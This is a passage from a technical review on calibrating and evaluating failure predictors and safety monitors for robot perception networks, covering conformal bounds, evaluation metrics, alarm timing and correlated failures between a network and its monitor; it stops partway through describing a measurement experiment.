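Suppose a failure predictor outputs 0.8 after training on data in which half the frames were failures, but the network fails on only 2% of frames in use. The score corresponds to odds of 4, the training odds of failure are 1, and the odds in use are 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. Multiplying the score's odds by the ratio of the odds in use to the training odds gives corrected odds of 4/49, which is a probability of about 7.5%.

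Counting frames gives the same answer. If the predictor is calibrated on its training data, failures get this score four times as often as good frames do, say 4% of failures and 1% of good frames. Out of 10,000 real frames, 8 of the 200 failures and 98 of the 9,800 good frames would then get this score, so 8 of the 106 frames with this score, or 7.5%, are failures. If missing a failure is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop only when the probability of failure is above 1/11, or 9.1%. It should therefore keep driving, but the uncorrected score would make it stop.

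The correction assumes what *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift, in which the share of each class changes but the inputs within each class do not. Synthetic failures can violate this assumption, because fog added by software may produce different scores from real fog. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found a similar problem in tabular data: the correction did not work when the training set contained artificial examples of the rare class, made by interpolating between real ones. Platt scaling on held-out data reduced the ECE from 0.061 to 0.021. For a robot, the held-out data should contain failures at their natural rate. If that rate is 2%, engineers have to label 10,000 frames to get 200 failures.

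Training on the natural share of failures would avoid the correction, but *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) shows that calibration gets worse as one class becomes rarer. The natural share also varies. If fog raises the failure rate from 2% to 20% and the scores within each class stay the same, an output of 0.8 corresponds to a 50% chance of failure instead of 7.5%.

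### A bound from ranked errors

The simplest way to recalibrate an error bound is to multiply every predicted standard deviation by the same factor. Valentin and colleagues, for example, suggested a 20% increase for runway corners. But a factor that corrects the variance can make coverage worse. For the larger YOLO-NAS network that Klushyn and colleagues tested, such a factor nearly halved the mismatch between predicted and actual error sizes, but the average gap between stated and observed coverage rose from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points, because the errors did not follow a normal distribution.

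Conformal prediction avoids assuming a distribution by setting the multiplier from ranked errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a depth network and 99% coverage, the steps are:

1. Set aside 999 frames with known depths that played no part in training the network or its variance head.
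2. Divide each absolute error by the predicted standard deviation, $s_i = |y_i-\mu_i|/\sigma_i$.
3. Sort these scores and call the 990th smallest $q$.
4. For each new frame, output the interval $\mu \pm q\sigma$.

For $n$ frames and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) gives the general rank as $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With the long-tailed noise in the earlier runway simulation, $q$ would be about 3.6. Assuming normally distributed noise would give 2.6, which is too small, and Chebyshev's inequality would require 10.

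The method works because, if the new frame comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 990 of those places, the score is no larger than $q$. This holds even if the predicted standard deviations are poor, but the intervals will then be too wide on easy frames and too narrow on hard ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore calls the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

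Very small risk limits require a lot of calibration data. The runway simulations of Bruvik and colleagues use a limit of 1 in 100,000, for which the method needs at least 99,999 calibration frames. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the bound is infinite.

### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee is

$$P\big(|y-\mu| \le q\sigma\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The probability is an average over new frames and over the random selection of calibration frames. This assumes the frames are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order.

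A robot has only one calibration set, so its actual coverage may be above or below 99%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage for independent frames, which in this example is Beta(990, 10). Coverage is between 98.3% and 99.5% for 95% of calibration sets. A designer can instead take the 995th smallest score, which widens the bound but gives more than 95% confidence that this particular multiplier covers at least 99% of frames.

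### Consecutive frames

Video frames are not exchangeable, because an error in one frame usually persists into the next. At 30 frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover only 33 seconds of driving, perhaps a single street.

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why the method often works on dependent data anyway. In their simulation, the loss of coverage was proportional to the length of the dependence divided by the number of calibration points, and they prove a bound of this kind for a broad class of processes, so a longer recording helps. But their result that the bound is tight concerns stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time, so it does not cover a drive from day into night.

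A bound can have correct average coverage and still fail on several frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, a 99% bound fails on average on 18 frames a minute. If those frames are consecutive, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 12 m with a wrong bound.

One answer is to treat each whole run as a single example, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) does. If engineers record the highest score in each of 999 runs and use the 990th smallest of these maxima as the bound, it holds throughout a new run with 99% probability. This requires 999 runs instead of 999 frames, and the bound is wider because it must hold for a run's worst frame.

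*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets an alarm threshold for a two-armed robot from the highest score in each calibration run. These runs are all successful, so the method limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. To limit misses to 5% on average, engineers could collect 99 independent failures and trigger the alarm at or above the fifth-lowest score among them. The collected failures must be representative of future ones, and this threshold does not limit false alarms.

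### Changing conditions

Probabilities and bounds calibrated on clear days are not guaranteed to hold in fog. If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can give more weight to calibration frames from conditions that have become more common. Barber and Pananjady note that this information is rarely available for time series. Other methods adjust the bound as new errors appear, but a robot can use them only if it learns the true answer soon after making a prediction, for instance from a better sensor.

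A third approach enlarges the bound in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a version that preserves coverage for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. For example, if new conditions can change the probability of any event by at most 0.5 percentage points, calibrating for 99.5% coverage preserves 99%. If they can change it by one percentage point, no finite multiplier can guarantee 99%. Engineers also have to choose the distance without measuring the new conditions first.

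The robot can cause the change itself. With a larger safety margin, it may stay further from obstacles, where its depth errors are larger, so the original calibration no longer applies. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies this problem for groups of robots that update their margins, and adds a correction for the change in the scores. Recalibrating with the new margin would also work, but only if the margin then stays fixed.

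### The dangerous state

Suppose glass doors appear in 0.5% of frames, and in all of those frames the depth network is badly wrong but predicts a small standard deviation. The bound can fail at every glass door and still cover 99% of all frames, because those failures are only half of the permitted 1%. More calibration data from the same building would not change this.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which robots follow a leader by camera. Perception errors grow as the leader approaches the edge of the image, where even a small error can make a follower lose sight of it. A single multiplier makes the bounds needlessly wide near the centre and can make them too narrow near the edge. The paper therefore uses Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the states into regions and calibrates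 each separately, guaranteeing average coverage within each region.

Each region then needs its own data. At 99% coverage, the minimum is 99 frames per region, and about 1,000 are needed for the narrow range of coverage calculated above. The dangerous regions usually have the fewest frames. The robot must also recognise which region it is in, which is difficult if that depends on the estimate being checked. Angelopoulos and Bates note that guaranteeing coverage for every individual input is impossible in general. A hazard such as glass doors therefore gets its own guarantee only if someone defines a region for it in advance.

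### Frames without an alarm

If a robot switches to its fallback whenever the predictor raises an alarm, it relies on the bound only in the remaining frames. Coverage there can be lower than in all frames together. In the worst case, every frame outside the bound is one without an alarm, so

$$P(\text{outside} \mid \text{no alarm}) \le \frac{\alpha}{P(\text{no alarm})}$$

A 99% bound allows 1% of all frames to fall outside it, and all of those could be frames with no alarm. If the monitor raises no alarm on 80% of frames, up to 1.25% of those frames can therefore be outside the bound. TRIM, the lidar monitor described earlier, left only about a fifth of frames without an alarm at its strictest published threshold, which would raise the limit to about 5%.

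Klushyn and colleagues found that discarding uncertain outputs can worsen calibration even when it removes bad ones. They discarded the 16% to 17% of body keypoints with the largest predicted uncertainty. With their Student-t distribution, the average coverage gap for the remaining keypoints rose from about 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points.

Engineers can avoid the problem by fixing the alarm threshold first, running the predictor on the calibration frames, and calculating $q$ only from the frames without an alarm. If the frames are exchangeable, the guarantee applies to new frames without an alarm. If the predictor flags 20% of frames, engineers need about 1,250 labelled frames to have 999 left for calculating $q$. They must recalculate $q$ whenever they change the threshold or retrain the predictor.

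## Measuring a failure predictor, and what a control loop needs from it

A well-calibrated failure predictor can still be useless, so researchers also measure how well its scores separate failures from good outputs. Most of these measures treat the test data as a set of separate frames. But a robot sees frames in sequence, and whether an undetected failure leads to a crash depends on that sequence and on the robot's speed and distance from obstacles.

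### Two rankings of ten frames

Suppose the primary network processes ten frames and fails on two of them. Two predictors rank the frames from most to least trustworthy. Predictor A ranks the failures 4th and 10th, and predictor B ranks them 6th and 7th.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.63 | A |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 63% | 38% | B |
| Share of failures at 50% coverage | 20% | 0% | B |
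| Share of failures at 90% coverage | 11% | 22% | A |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.120 | 0.112 | B |
| Generalised area | 0.070 | 0.080 | A |

Two failures and eight good frames make 16 pairs for the AUROC. A orders 11 of them correctly and B orders 10.

To find the false alarm rate at 95% detection, engineers lower the alarm threshold until the predictor flags at least 95% of failures, then count the good frames it also flags. There are only two failures here, so each predictor has to flag both. To do that, A must flag every frame from place 4 down, which includes five of the eight good frames, while B flags three good frames.

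The risk-coverage curve describes a robot that acts on the most trusted frames and rejects the rest. For each coverage, it gives the selective risk, the share of failures among the accepted frames. *ShiftGuard* (2026) calculates the area under the curve as the average risk after accepting one frame, two frames and so on up to all $N$. If $F_k$ is the number of failures among the $k$ most trusted frames, the area is

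$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{F_k}{k}$$

An older version is the error versus failure-rate curve, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with ALERT and Daftry and colleagues used for their forest drone. It plots the average depth error of the retained images, so it doesn't need a cut-off for what counts as a failure. The name is confusing because the horizontal axis is really coverage. Daftry and colleagues define the failure rate as the share of images on which the system gives no output, but they calculate the curve by keeping that share of images.

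### The generalised area

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual area gives too much weight to the failures ranked as most trustworthy. Swapping a failure in place $k$ with a good frame just below it changes only one term of the sum, by $1/k$. With ten frames, moving a failure from place 1 to place 2 lowers the area by 0.1, while moving one from place 9 to place 10 lowers it by 0.011. This is why B has the better area in the table even though it orders fewer pairs correctly.

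Their remedy is to divide the accepted failures by the number of all frames, $F_k/N$, instead of the number accepted. Every swap then changes the area by the same amount. The result is the rate of undetected failures averaged over all thresholds, and it follows from the AUROC and the primary network's accuracy $a$:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For predictor A, this is $0.3125 \times 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.07$.

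Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching from the old area to the new one changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a dropout score did better on the old area than a method with both higher accuracy and a better ranking. A few very confident failures on ambiguous or mislabeled images caused this. The old area can therefore magnify the effect of annotation errors, which are common in driving datasets.

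For a single primary network, $a$ is fixed, so the generalised area ranks predictors exactly as AUROC does. It is more useful for comparing whole systems, for example when an ensemble changes both the outputs and the uncertainty scores. Both areas average over thresholds that no robot would use, such as one that rejects nine frames in ten. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area over only the relevant range.

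### Disagreement at the chosen threshold

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a robot uses only one, and the predictor with the higher AUROC may do worse there. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an example in street scenes. They counted a connected region of one predicted class as a failure if it overlapped no true region of that class. On 200 clear-weather images, one predictor had an AUROC of 0.842 and another 0.838. When each kept the 90% of regions in every image that it rated least likely to fail, the predictor with the higher AUROC kept more failures, 24.7% against 24.5%.

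The difference is small, with a 95% interval from almost zero to half a percentage point. It may also come from how the two measures weight images. The AUROC pools all regions, so an image with 200 regions counts far more than one with 20, while the share of failures weights every image equally. Kang and colleagues point this out and do not claim to know the cause.

Their results in bad weather show a larger problem with relying on AUROC, which does not depend on how common failures are even though the robot's risk does. AUROC fell to 0.71 and 0.75 for the two predictors, a seemingly moderate loss, but the share of failures among the retained regions more than doubled, to about 57%, because the segmentation network itself failed more often.

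The usual area-under-the-curve scores can hide the same kind of disagreement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method can score well because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet miss more of the critical cases at 80%. AUROC can also barely change while the false alarm rate moves. When Yatbaz and colleagues lengthened their lidar monitor's window from four frames to eight, the AUROC rose by 0.005, while the false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 83% to 77%.

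### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measures that describe what an alarm does for the whole system. Let $S$ be the total safety score of everything that happens after an image, and $M$ the progress the robot makes on its task. They compare three systems: the network alone, the network with its monitor, and an imaginary perfect network. Averaged over all images,

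$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{monitored}} - S_{\text{alone}}$$
$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{monitored}}$$
$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{alone}} - M_{\text{monitored}}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network alone. In the simplest case, where every failure is equally bad and every false alarm equally disruptive, the safety gain is the share of all images that are detected failures, the residual hazard is the share that are undetected failures, and the availability cost is the share that are false alarms.

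Dario and colleagues used this simple version in their runway study. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Checks | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| Position and image statistics | 0.127 | 0.275 | 65% | 19.5% |
| Position and activations | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72% | 17.6% |
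| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59% | 17.7% |

Checking the aircraft's position and the image statistics cut the hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 but rejected 35% of all images. This was only slightly better than rejecting 35% at random, which would have cut the hazard to 0.131. Replacing the image statistics with activations gave the same hazard while rejecting fewer images, so position and activations are clearly the better pair on these clean images. Adding the image statistics back as a third check rejected almost five more good images for every extra failure it caught.

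Any alarm, even a random one, lowers the residual hazard in this calculation, so that number means little without a measure of the lost availability. The share of wrong outputs among accepted images is also useful to report because random alarms don't change it.

The primary network also limits what any predictor can achieve. The accuracy of the outputs used can't exceed the network's overall accuracy divided by the coverage, which is the fraction of outputs used. This is the same limit that MetaErr's published results exceeded. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a target is feasible in medical diagnosis. The runway network was right on 79.8% of images, so if the aircraft had to use 90% of the network's outputs, at least 11% of those would be wrong, even with a perfect predictor.

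### Counting accidents instead of frames

Guerin and colleagues also tested how much the simple version leaves out. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the test car braked if its detector found a person in its path. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether the detected boxes were consistent between frames, and any alarm stopped the car. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults.

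| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors per frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the frame-level errors with few false alarms, but it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. It lost so much time because it never restarted after an alarm, so one false alarm early in a run removed all the driving that would have followed. If 6.5% of frames raised false alarms at random, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames. A car that could restart would lose less time.

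A false alarm can make a robot less safe. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has lost its position and must choose a landing zone from a camera image. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. When they scored the monitor by how many unsafe zones it rejected, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard was 0.195. When they scored the landing places the system finally chose, the gain was only 0.108 and the hazard was 0.212. Rejecting a good zone sometimes left the drone with a worse one, and the miss rate does not measure that loss.

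### Misses by region and severity

A perception contract permits different errors in different states, so a predictor with a low average miss rate can still miss many failures in the states where the contract permits the least error. Suppose a depth network fails on 900 frames with distant obstacles and 100 with close ones. The predictor misses 5% of the failures with distant obstacles and 60% of those with close ones. Its overall miss rate is only 10.5%, but it misses most of the failures that could cause an immediate collision.

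Weighting by severity makes this visible. If region $r$ of the state space has $n_r$ failures, a miss rate of $m_r$ and a severity of $c_r$ per failure, the weighted miss rate is

$$\frac{\sum_r n_r\, m_r\, c_r}{\sum_r n_r\, c_r}$$

If a close failure is 100 times as bad as a distant one, the weighted miss rate in the example is 55%.

Engineers have to calculate $m_r$ at the threshold the robot will use, and they need enough failures in each region. If a predictor catches all 50 recorded failures at close range, its true miss rate there could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the 50 failures are independent, and consecutive frames of the same parked van would not be.

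### Warning time and braking time

A correct alarm is of no use to a car that can no longer stop. In simulated driving, *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts a collision as preventable only if the need to brake arises at least

$$\frac{v}{6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}} + 0.4\ \mathrm{s}$$

before contact, where $v$ is the car's speed. The fraction is the time the car takes to stop when it brakes at 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the total is 3.7 seconds.

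The same two numbers limit how late an alarm may come. Suppose a stopped truck comes into view 60 m ahead of a car moving at 20 m/s, and the detector misses it. Braking takes $v^2/(2 \times 6) = 33$ m, which leaves 27 m, or 1.33 seconds. If the car takes 0.4 seconds to react, the alarm must come within 0.93 seconds. At ten frames a second, at most nine frames can pass without an alarm. A predictor that averages its scores over ten frames could let all nine pass before its score crosses the threshold.

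Replaying failures in a simulator tests the alarm and the fallback together. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated scenarios that had ended in collisions, this time applying full braking from the moment of the alarm. The vehicle avoided the collision in 82 of them, which is good evidence that the alarms came early enough. But as with the forest drone, nobody had yet tried the fallback at other times, so how much the monitor contributed is unknown.

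*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms, shows why that comparison matters. It restored simulated robots to many points before a task failure and tested whether they could still recover. For one of its two robot policies, alarms at random times came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so late alarms were partly due to how early the chance of recovery disappeared. Every failed attempt in the data also ran to the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps reached a perfect AUROC of 1.

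### Scattered misses and a missed second

Two hypothetical predictors run on a ten-minute drive of 6,000 frames, in which the network fails on 200. Both output the same set of scores for the failures and the same set for the good frames, but at different moments. Each misses ten failures. One misses ten single frames scattered through the drive and raises alarms on the frames around them. The other misses ten frames in a row, starting when the truck comes into view at 60 m.

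They have the same AUROC, miss rate, false alarm rate and risk-coverage curve, because none of these depends on the order of the frames. If the misses are scattered, the car brakes at most one frame late, but if they fill a whole second, it exceeds its nine-frame allowance and hits the truck.

A per-frame miss rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a predictor misses an entire failure. Suppose each failure lasts ten frames and the miss rate is 20%. If the misses were independent, the predictor would miss all ten frames in about one in ten million failures. If it either catches or misses each failure as a whole, it misses one in five. The more relevant measure is the share of continuous failures for which no alarm comes in time.

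The permitted length of a run of missed detections depends on the rest of the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a case in which a tracker keeps tracking a stopped car through short gaps in detection. It loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The tracker helps only if the detector has already found the car.

Scattered misses can be dangerous too. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) pairs each dangerous driving scenario with the patterns of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. A pattern may be a run of misses or a looser condition, such as missing an object within 20 m in at least 30% of frames. Engineers can find the patterns by simulation and then count how often each occurs without an alarm. This also gives them a starting point for estimating a failure probability per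 hour.

### How often the fallback fires

At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means about 1,800 false alarms per hour of good driving. If they come in runs of ten, the car stops needlessly 180 times an hour, but if they are scattered, it may stop so often that it hardly moves. Engineers therefore need to know the number of separate fallbacks per hour or per kilometre, and how long each one lasts.

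Whether that number is acceptable depends on what the fallback costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate a break-even false alarm rate, above which it would be better never to intervene. In a simplified form, it is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,s}{c}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ is the share of failures the monitor catches, $s$ is the saving from each catch, and $c$ is the loss from each false alarm. In one test, 14% of attempts failed and the monitor caught 88% of them. Its alarms came so late that each catch saved time worth 0.09 resets of the robot, while each false alarm lost the equivalent of 1.24 resets. The monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its rate was 7.3%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have broken even at only 2.0% to 3.3%. In the study's main comparisons, the monitors came out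 ahead in 61 of 75 verdicts based on the usual detection and timing measures, but none of the 15 comparisons of savings and losses showed an advantage over never intervening.

These limits are strict because a failure in that study wasted time but did no damage. For a robot that could hit someone, $s$ is much larger. If its network fails on 2% of frames, the predictor catches 80% of these failures, and each catch prevents ten times as much loss as a needless stop causes, the break-even rate is 16%.

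A common way to reduce needless stops is to wait for several alarms in a row. Requiring three would cut the 1,800 false alarms per hour to between four and five if they were independent, but in practice they persist from frame to frame, so the reduction would be smaller. Waiting for three alarms always uses at least two more of the nine frames the car can spare, and one frame without an alarm restarts the count.

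## Whether the predictor fails when the network fails

A robot with a failure predictor is in danger when the network fails and the predictor raises no alarm on the same frame. The probability of this joint failure is

$$P(\text{failure and no alarm}) = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure})$$

The formula is exact if its last factor, the miss rate, is measured on the failures this network has in use. But engineers may have measured it on artificial failures or on an older version of the network. Each rate can then be correct for its own test while their product is far too low.

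### A few hard frames

Suppose 1% of frames are hard for both the network and the predictor, perhaps because the sun is shining into the camera.

| Frames | Share of frames | Network fails | Predictor misses | Undetected failures, share of all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 60% | 0.300% |
| All | 100% | 0.60% | 1.6% | 0.301% |

Multiplying the two averages, 0.60% and 1.6%, gives an undetected failure rate of 0.0095%, but the true rate is about 32 times as high. At ten frames a second, that is 108 undetected failures an hour instead of three.

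The 1.6% miss rate is wrong because it is averaged over frames instead of failures. Ordinary frames make up 99% of the drive but only a sixth of the failures. The miss rate averaged over failures is 50%.

Engineers who record real failures on representative drives will measure the 50% miss rate, which already reflects the predictor's tendency to fail when the network does. If they instead create failures by deleting detected objects from randomly chosen frames, they will measure about 1.6%, because nearly all the deletions fall on ordinary frames. This holds even if the artificial failures are exactly as easy to catch as real ones on the same kind of frame.

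A predictor's miss rate can differ greatly between test conditions. The image-statistics check of Dario and colleagues missed no failures under the heaviest artificial noise but missed 80% of them on clean images. Combining the miss rate from the noise test with the network's failure rate on clean images would predict no undetected failures, but the actual rate on clean images was about 16%.

### The difficulty argument

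Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. If each of two versions failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why this estimate is too optimistic even if the teams never communicate.

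They defined the difficulty $\theta(x)$ of an input $x$ as the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. For two programs drawn independently from that population and a random input $X$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathrm{E}[\theta(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

The probability that both programs fail on the same input is the product of their separate failure rates plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

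*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example with five inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the formula gives 0.37%, about 110 times as much.

A network and its predictor have different tasks, so they need separate difficulty functions. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Applied to a failure predictor, with $f(x)$ as the chance that the network fails on frame $x$ and $m(x)$ as the chance that the predictor would miss that failure, their result becomes

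$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = \bar f\,\bar m + \mathrm{Cov}(f,m)$$

The bars denote averages over all frames. The covariance is positive if the predictor tends to miss failures on frames where the network tends to fail. In the example with hard frames, the covariance contributes 0.29 of the 0.30 percentage points.

The covariance can also be negative, which would make the joint rate lower than the product. Training a predictor on the network's recorded failures is an attempt to achieve this, since the predictor should be best at recognising the situations in which the network fails most. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. According to their review, Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from one set of independently written programs and a negative one from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately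 seeded errors.

A second system can still help when its failures are not independent of the first's. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of a program, which ran on a million test cases. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. But groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were worse than some single versions.

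### Sources of dependence and their remedies

Standards for safety-critical electronics already require sufficient independence between a learned component and its safety monitor, as Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) explain in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. Engineers have to look for common causes that disable both, and for cascades, in which the failure of one causes the other to fail.

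If a pedestrian is invisible in the image, neither the network nor a predictor that reads the same image can detect them. A different kind of sensor removes many of these cases, but not all, because dense fog affects lidar as well as cameras.

When the network and its failure predictor learn from the same data and labels, gaps in either can make both wrong about the same object, such as a glass door. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that redundant learned components should use different training data and come from different teams. This helps with glass doors only if the other data include correctly labeled ones.

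A predictor that reads the network's activations depends on features that may not respond to an object the network misses. A predictor that reads only the raw image avoids this problem, but in the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, image-only predictors were less accurate than those that used activations. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same trade-off for software, where a very different but less reliable second program can make the pair worse. Engineers should therefore choose the predictor that fails together with the network least often at an acceptable false alarm rate, even if it shares more with the network.

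Yatbaz and colleagues point out that a network that misses an object may produce no candidate detection for it, which leaves a confidence-based predictor without the evidence it needs.

Consistency checks can restore some of that evidence. The geometric check on runway corners detects one badly placed corner, but it can miss an error that shifts all four together, because they still fit a possible aircraft position. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that raised an alarm when a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the network's output without leaving the monitored area. In 100 difficult scenarios, the network failed 31 times without any internal warning, and the monitor flagged 29 of those failures. It missed the other two because it relied on the network's labels, and the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. With only 31 failures,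 the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

Combining predictors that use different evidence may also help, but predictors can miss failures almost independently without being useful. The three runway checks that Dario and colleagues tested together missed 52% of failures, close to the 49% expected if their misses were independent. However, two of the three flagged failures hardly more often than good outputs, and checks that raised alarms at random would also miss failures independently.

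### Evidence from two networks

Gupta and Singla (2026) count shared failures unusually directly in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, though for medical images. Their primary network outlines polyps, which are growths in the bowel. Another network outlines polyps in the same image, and a small overlap between the outlines serves as a warning.

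The primary network found no polyp in 177 of 1,223 images, and all 177 were failures. A twin network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights found none in 201. Both networks found nothing in 130 images, compared with the roughly 29 expected if their blank outputs were independent.

SegFormer, a network with a different design, shared far fewer of the primary network's blank outputs than the twin did. Before the comparison, Gupta and Singla removed 25 images in which SegFormer and the primary network had both found nothing. With those images included, SegFormer was also blank on 25 of the primary network's 202 blank outputs, or 12%. The twin was blank on 73% of the 177 that remained after the removal.

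The twin's AUROC of 0.923 barely reflects this problem because the score treats two blank outlines as complete disagreement. That works when every test image contains a polyp, but on a robot with a clear path ahead, it would raise a false alarm whenever both networks correctly found nothing. If two blank outlines counted as agreement, the twin would have missed at least 130 of the 236 failures (55%).

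MedSAM, a large medical segmentation model, differed most from the primary network in design, but its input included a box drawn around the primary network's outline. At the published threshold, it flagged only the 177 blank outputs and missed all 59 failures in which the primary network had outlined something, a cascading failure of the kind the safety standards warn about.

Research on other models suggests that shared errors are common. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found only positive correlations between models' errors, including on image data, and models with similar designs tended to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one benchmark and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rates. More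 accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. The percentages are weak evidence about vision networks, but a predictor based on disagreement between networks would miss errors that the networks have in common, and better networks might not reduce the proportion of such errors.

The best-known claim of independent information in robot vision has weaker support. Daftry and colleagues wrote that their drone's predictor captures information "orthogonal to the underlying perception system's beliefs". Their evidence is a better ranking of images by depth error, which shows that the predictor added information to the depth system's own variance. It doesn't show how often the predictor missed the depth system's failures, or whether those misses were concentrated among the hardest images. Both systems also used the same forward camera, so neither could detect a twig too thin for the camera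 to resolve.

### When the network improves

Improving the network can make the predictor's miss rate worse. Suppose that, in the earlier example, engineers eliminate all the failures on ordinary frames. The network's failure rate falls from 0.60% to 0.50%, but the miss rate rises from 50% to 60% because only the hard failures remain. The rate of undetected failures stays at 0.30%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

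In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli observed an even worse outcome in a driving simulator. They tested a driving network at five stages of training, with 2,400 scenarios at each stage. A conventional program monitored the network and braked if it detected an imminent collision using lidar. The driving network did not use lidar.

| Average over four traffic levels | Stage 2 | Stage 5 |
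|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, network alone | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

Without the monitor, the better network crashed less often than the old one, but with the monitor it crashed more often. In the lightest traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the old network's crashes but only 57% of the better network's. Multiplying the better network's crash rates by the monitor's miss rates on the old network would have given an estimate of 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the actual rate.

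These cars crashed far more often than any real vehicle could be allowed to, and some of the crashes may have come from bad driving decisions rather than perception failures. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without estimating how common it is. The result still shows that a separate sensor and a monitor without machine learning are not enough to justify multiplying the rates.

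### An experiment to measure dependence

Terrosi and colleagues' method provides a good starting point. They recorded each run without the monitor, then replayed it and logged the monitor's alarms. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash, so that an early false alarm could not prevent the situation they wanted to study. For a camera-based failure predictor, an experiment could proceed as follows:

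1. Fix the versions of the network and predictor and the alarm threshold. Drive in the places and conditions of normal use, with a safety driver, and log alarms without acting on them.
2. Identify failures with a reference that works on a different physical principle. Have people check a random sample of the frames with neither a failure label nor an alarm.
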